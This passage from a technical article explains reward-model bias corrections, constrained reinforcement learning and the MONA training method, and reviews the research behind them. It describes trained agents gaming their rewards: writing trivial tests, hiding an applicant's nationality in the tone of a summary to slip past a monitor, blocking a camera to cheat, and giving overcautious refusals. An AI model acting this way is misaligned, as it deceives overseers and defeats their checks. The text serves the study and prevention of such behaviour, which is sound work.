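A length penalty can also encourage other unwanted behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a similar penalty still exploited its reward model, this time through overcautious refusals. A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

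### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained with the original reward and the policy trained with the corrected one. They ask whether the true quality of the responses changed and whether any other bias shifted:

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
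| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The 8-point length penalty belongs in the bottom right cell. A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a clean one, because quality improves while the new bias goes unmeasured. Overcorrection can happen when the correction is too strong or the feature it removes carries information about quality.

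The effect of a correction can also depend on the data used to build it. For example, a length correction fitted to human judgements may have a different effect from one fitted to AI judgements.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, the *audit distribution*. But training depends on how the reward model scores the responses that the policy itself produces, the *policy-induced distribution*. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audit distribution alone can reliably distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection, even if the auditors know the true quality of every response in the set.

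The proof constructs cases that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes. Suppose each response has a length, a confidence and a quality, and the reward model adds the three together. The correction removes length from the sum. In the audit set, the three features are normally distributed and unrelated to one another.

In the reference policy's responses, they may be related. Covariance measures how far two features rise and fall together. With normal distributions, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has a simple consequence. Rewarding length with 1 point per unit raises the average of any other feature by its covariance with length, divided by β. Removing the reward for length reverses this:

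$$\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})}{\beta} \qquad \text{change in quality} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

With β at 1, four reference policies could give these results:

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
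| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the reference policy. They share the same reward model, correction and audit set, so their audit scores are identical. A larger audit set, or one that covers more features, would not help if it were still separate from what the policy writes.

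In one case, the developer can estimate the changes without training anything. If the audit set consists of the reference policy's own responses and the developer knows β, they can use the formula for the best policy to predict how training will reweight those responses. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely writes, because the audit set then contains few of them.

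Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve to scores and lengths across all prompts and subtracts it. On general requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across prompts, but slightly increased it within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116. The within-prompt correlation matters when a reward model picks the best of 64 responses, because it compares only responses to the same prompt. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, this correlation went from 0.065 to −0.138, so a mild preference for longer responses became a stronger preference for shorter ones.

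On school mathematics, the same correction reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's share of correct choices from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe method did better. On general requests, it improved the chosen responses for four of the five reward models but made them worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Three of the researchers had also developed the probe method, so the comparison is not fully independent.

### What 30 published corrections reported

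Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None gave enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting another. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' new tests. Another 12 measured the trained policy and reported better quality, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure how quality changed on the policy's own responses.

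None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses, even though many targeted length. Some of the corrections probably worked, but the published results don't show whether a success was clean or contaminated.

### Paired comparisons

To check whether a reward favours a particular feature of the text, a developer can prepare two versions of each response that differ only in that feature and score both with each reward separately. For the goblins, this would mean adding a creature metaphor to some answers and removing one from others. Editing in both directions matters because rewriting can itself make a text worse. If the rewriting alone lowers the score, the edited version will score lower in both cases, but if the reward favours the metaphor, the version containing it will score higher in both.

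If the metaphor doesn't affect the reward, each version should score higher in about half the pairs. In 100 pairs, the same version would be unlikely to score higher 61 or more times by chance. A developer should also compare the average size of the difference with β, since even a small bonus has a large effect when β is small.

Tool calls need more care, because removing a useful call may also change the answer. A developer can instead add a useless call to a finished response without changing the answer. An outcome reward would give both versions the same score, so any difference in score must come from the call.

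### Counting actions during training

Paired comparisons test the reward, so they cannot detect a preference that comes from the training algorithm, such as the preference for longer wrong answers that GRPO produces. A developer can detect such preferences by recording how often the model calls each tool, refuses, abstains or asks for confirmation during training, along with its average response length, and comparing these figures with the starting model's.

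The counts should also cover prompts to which a reward does not apply. If OpenAI's researchers had tracked creature words only under the Nerdy instructions, they would have missed the spread to other prompts. It also helps to count the action separately on questions where it is useful and questions where it is not, because an overall average would combine needless web searches on mathematics problems with useful ones on factual questions.

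Measuring a rare habit reliably takes a large sample. In a sample of 10,000 replies, calculator hacking would rise from about one case with GPT-5.2 to three or four with GPT-5.4, a difference that could easily be chance.

Counting also requires knowing what to count, and nobody would have put goblins on a list of risky actions. A developer can instead compare how often two versions of a model use every word and every tool, then inspect the largest changes, or run an open-ended audit like the one in the deployment simulation.

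### Measuring several features on the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that a developer who has corrected a reward use both the old and new versions, either to choose the best of several responses or for a short training run. The developer then compares the resulting responses on quality and on several features that the correction did not target, which for a length correction should include at least confidence and sycophancy. They prove that this comparison is enough to distinguish the outcomes in their table if the developer can measure true quality and has listed the relevant biases.

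They add three precautions:

- Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.
- Report how widely the scores are spread before and after the correction, because a change of scale alters the policy even if every ranking stays the same.
- Measure quality with a judge that does not use the same criteria as the reward, or the judge will share the reward's mistakes.

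If quality falls, a developer can try weaker corrections. If removing half of the length bonus improves quality but removing all of it does not, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers quality, length was probably a useful indicator of quality.

These measurements cover only the features on the developer's list. A length correction that leaves confidence and sycophancy unchanged may still have altered formatting or the refusal rate. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to report only that they found no substitution among the features they measured.

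## When judging actions directly is the better choice

Removing a reward's preference for certain actions makes sense only if the developer doesn't want that preference. Searches cost money, abrupt movements wear out motors and many readers want short answers, so a reward that ignores these concerns also gives the agent the wrong goal. Judging actions can also be safer than judging results, because an agent may find a harmful way to get a result that scores well.

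### Charging what an action costs

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the developer and each search costs 0.02 in the same units. A search is then worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.02. An agent penalised $k$ per search will make it if the increase is more than $k$. Unless $k$ is 0.02, the agent makes the wrong choice whenever the increase lies between $k$ and 0.02.

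The table assumes that the gain from searching is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 across questions. The net value is the gain in right answers minus the true cost of the searches.

| Price per search | Questions with a search | Net value per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.080 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.081 |
| 0.04 | 80% | 0.080 |
| 0.06 | 70% | 0.077 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.065 |

The loss grows with the square of the error in the search penalty, so a rough estimate of a search's cost is good enough here, but a penalty five times too high wastes a fifth of the value. Accuracy is slightly lower when the penalty equals the true cost than when there is no penalty, because the agent skips searches that would have helped a little. A small drop in accuracy after a developer introduces a penalty therefore doesn't prove that the penalty has distorted the agent's behaviour.

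The penalty for an action should depend on the resources it uses, not on its type. If one search uses a hundred times the resources of another, the same penalty for both will be wrong for at least one of them. A developer can also accidentally penalize the same thing twice, for example by adding a penalty for delay when users already give slow answers lower ratings. The training algorithm also has to preserve the size of the penalty, which GRPO does not do when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

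### Setting a limit and letting the price adjust

Developers often know how much of an action they can accept but not what each one costs. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets them state a limit instead of a price. The agent maximises its reward subject to an average of at most $d$ actions per episode, and the algorithm adjusts the price after each batch:

$$k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ k + \eta(\bar{n} - d)\right)$$

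Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of actions in the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it, but never drops below zero.

In the search example, suppose the developer allows 0.6 searches per question and $\eta$ is 0.1. At a price of zero the agent searches on every question, so the price rises to 0.04. The agent then searches on 80% of questions, and the price rises to 0.06, then 0.07, and settles at 0.08. If $\eta$ were 0.5, the price would jump to 0.20, the agent would stop searching, the price would drop back to zero, and the cycle would repeat. (Both cases assume that the agent adapts fully between adjustments.)

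The final policy is the same as under a fixed price of 0.08, so a limit can distort behaviour as much as a price can. *CLAUSE* (2025), a method for training agents that search networks of linked facts, treats the final price as a shadow price, meaning the gain from relaxing the limit by one unit. Here one more search would gain 0.08 and has a true cost of 0.02, so the developer can tell that the limit is too strict and should be loosened.

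A limit on the average number of searches lets the agent search more on hard questions and less on easy ones, but a single request can still exceed the budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a hard limit, under which a run that exceeds its budget scores zero however good the answer. A developer who knows the accuracy a product needs can instead set a minimum level of performance and look for the shortest responses that reach it, as *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) does.

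### Eleven limits for a walking robot

Limits suit robots because many limits correspond to physical quantities. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. It used only three rewards, for following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly, and eleven limits for the rest. Some limits capped how often something undesirable happened, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, and others capped an average, such as the speed of a foot while it touched the ground.

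The usual way of adjusting a price is sensitive to its starting settings and often unstable, so they used a *logarithmic barrier*, which adds the following term for each limit:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log(d - C)$$

$C$ is the policy's current cost, $d$ is the limit and $t$ controls how sharply the barrier rises. The penalty rate for a small increase in cost is $1/(t(d-C))$. With $t$ at 100, this rate is 0.1 when the margin $d-C$ is 0.1, and 1 when the margin is 0.01. An untrained robot breaks most of the limits, so the algorithm starts with looser limits and tightens them as the robot improves.

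All seven robots satisfied their limits in simulation. The researchers changed only one reward weight, the one for torque, from robot to robot, although they also adapted some limits to each robot's size and shape. They then recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking by Raibo, one of the four-legged robots. Its joints were outside their permitted range of angle 0.7% of the time, of speed 0.1% and of torque 0.2%, against a limit of 2.5% for each.

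In a simpler example, the researchers started with a robot that dragged its feet, bumped its body and did not trot. Fixing this with penalties took nine rounds of tuning. They raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 to 10,000, and a strong penalty on slipping then made the robot worse at its task. Fixing it with limits took three rounds, one for each problem. The researchers chose the adjustments in both cases, so the exact number of rounds means little, but limits clearly took fewer because an engineer can choose a maximum slipping speed of 0.1 metres per second without knowing how large the other rewards are.

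The reward still had to be designed well, even with limits. Raibo initially followed commands less accurately than a robot trained with twelve tuned reward terms. Its average error was 0.498, compared with 0.359 for the other robot. Most of the gap came from the formula for the speed reward. When Kim and colleagues switched to the exponential formula used to train the other robot, Raibo's error fell to 0.367.

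### Limits on questions and tokens

When a request is unclear, a coding assistant can ask the user a question or start writing code. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to make this choice under a limit on the average number of questions. The programming problems had deliberately ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions, and GPT-4o-mini answered the model's questions. The limit counted individual questions, so the model could not avoid it by putting several in one message.

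| Limit during training | Questions per test problem | Unit tests passed, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3%, 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72–0.78 | 74.8%, 76.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 76.4%, 77.8% |

With a limit of 0.75 questions per problem on average, the model asked fewer questions than before training and wrote better code. It also asked more questions about problems with several faults, although it was not specifically rewarded for this. Limits of 0 and 0.25 made it worse than the untrained model. With limits of 1.5 and 2, the penalty for asking stayed near zero and the code still improved, so part of the benefit came from ordinary training. One run with a limit of 0.75 averaged 0.78 questions on the test problems because nothing enforces the limit after training.

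Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a limit on the average number of tokens. Their first version charged for every token and drove the model towards extremely short responses. They then charged only for tokens above the budget $B$:

$$R - \lambda \max\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\ 0\right)$$

Here $L$ is the response's length and $\lambda$ is the adjustable penalty weight. They also capped $\lambda$ at $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. At this cap, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 0, so it never scores below a short wrong answer.

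On four mathematics benchmarks, this cut the average response of DeepScaleR-1.5B from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Arora and Zanette's method, which uses a fixed penalty, reached 47.2% accuracy with 3,277 tokens. On another model, the accuracy advantage was smaller, at 44.6% compared with 43.6%, again with fewer tokens.

One argument for an adjustable penalty is that it can fall to zero once the model stays within its budget, whereas a fixed penalty trains the model for something other than the task. But the adjustable penalty can stay at zero only if the model remains within the budget without it. Otherwise the penalty stays positive and continues to affect what the model learns.

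### Rewarding approval instead of later results

Penalties and limits on types of action rely on the outcome reward being sound. If an agent can influence how its work is measured, an outcome reward can teach it to do so. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action for later rewards, including rewards that the action made easier to fake.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action is chosen to maximise

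$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge without seeing what the action eventually leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step. This uses feedback on actions as advice about each choice, so the agent cannot profit by accumulating praise.

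Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.7. The program later earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.7 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA judges the tests only by the overseer's score, so it favours thorough ones.

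Farquhar and colleagues built this task using Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they told to program badly so that it had room to improve. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same answer and programs that were correct only for those tests. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on hidden tests.

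In the second task, the agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored above 70%, although a monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone, for example by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA agent scored about 70%, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

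In the third task, an agent had to push a box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated from the original team's published data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

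In the two language-model tasks, both methods received the same feedback on each step, so the difference in results came from removing credit for later rewards. But the tasks were short and designed to make cheating possible. In comments on the blog post *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, a reader asked for tests on ordinary tasks, and the researchers agreed that these were still needed.

### What the overseer must not know

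MONA stops working if the approval depends on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by giving the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring its decision. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone influenced the frozen copy's decision.

An overseer who predicts outcomes very well can cause the same problem. If approval equals the future reward under the best policy, MONA provably finds that policy. But when the measured reward is flawed, the best policy under that reward includes the cheat.

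Filan (2025), interviewing Lindner in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, describes the danger as an overseer who foresees a high score but not how the agent would get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score will not reward the first step towards it, and one who also foresees the method will object. Lindner thinks this combination is unlikely when a person reasons about a plan, but accepts that it could happen with a prediction market.

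Filan also asks why MONA worked in the programming task. Trivial tests can be correct, so a judge that looked only at correctness would not have rated thorough tests higher. Lindner replies that the language model judging the tests probably did rate thorough ones slightly higher, as a person would, and that the team did not try a judge without this preference. MONA therefore needs an overseer that rates the first step of a cheat at least slightly lower than an honest step.

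MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer for each test, and the researchers discouraged this with a length penalty. It likewise cannot stop a chatbot from flattering users in a single reply.

It is hard to estimate how much performance MONA loses. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each state, MONA does at least as well on the measured reward as copying the expert. But it may miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks a top player might have approved of the move, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on a strong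 amateur's approval to measure how far it could surpass the amateur.

Heath tried replacing exact approval with trained classifiers. The best version never cheated but completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely completes a task has little chance to cheat at it, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

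In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix most cheating. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They also warned against training an agent to satisfy a weak monitor, because the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour.

### The case for judging only results

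Every reward for an action gives the agent another way to score points without doing the task. Zhao and colleagues give this as one reason for rewarding only finished tasks, and add that the agent can then succeed with any sequence of messages and tool calls. When they trained on customer-service tasks, they dropped a requirement that the agent tell the user certain facts, such as how many items were in stock, because it made correct tool use harder to learn. This also shows the weakness of their approach, since a customer may have wanted that information.

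Rewards for actions also build in the designer's assumptions about how to do the task. The engineers chose a trot for their robots and used one of the eleven limits to specify when each foot should touch the ground. The robots that minimised energy found their gaits without such instructions. MONA is similarly restrictive because an agent learns only strategies that its overseer can appreciate. If the overseer is easy to impress, the agent may also learn actions that look useful but accomplish nothing.

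These arguments are strongest when a program can check the result reliably, the agent cannot interfere with the check, and mistakes during training do no harm. A mathematics problem or a game of Go meets all three conditions. If the actions also use few resources, leaving out a penalty for them does little damage, as the search example showed. Even then, outcome rewards do not prevent needless tool calls.

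If actions do substantial harm that the developer can estimate, a penalty for each action is better because the agent can still act when the benefit justifies it. A limit is better when the developer knows a safe range or a fixed capacity but cannot express the harm in units of reward. A limit is also easier to reuse when the other rewards change size, as they did between robots. With either method, the outcome reward still determines what the agent tries to achieve.

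Rewarding each step only for the overseer's approval, with no credit from later steps, is most useful when the agent could corrupt the measurement of the result, or when serious harm would appear too late to correct. It requires an overseer who can judge each step better than the finished work. A process reward model does not provide the same protection if training still adds the scores of later steps to a step's reward. Safe-completions also depend on the judge, which must be able to recognise a harmful detail.

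The right step size depends on what the agent can do. An agent can hide a complete cheat within a step that is too large, but the overseer may learn too little about the plan from a very small one. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. They do not know how small that would have to be for an agent much more capable than its overseer.
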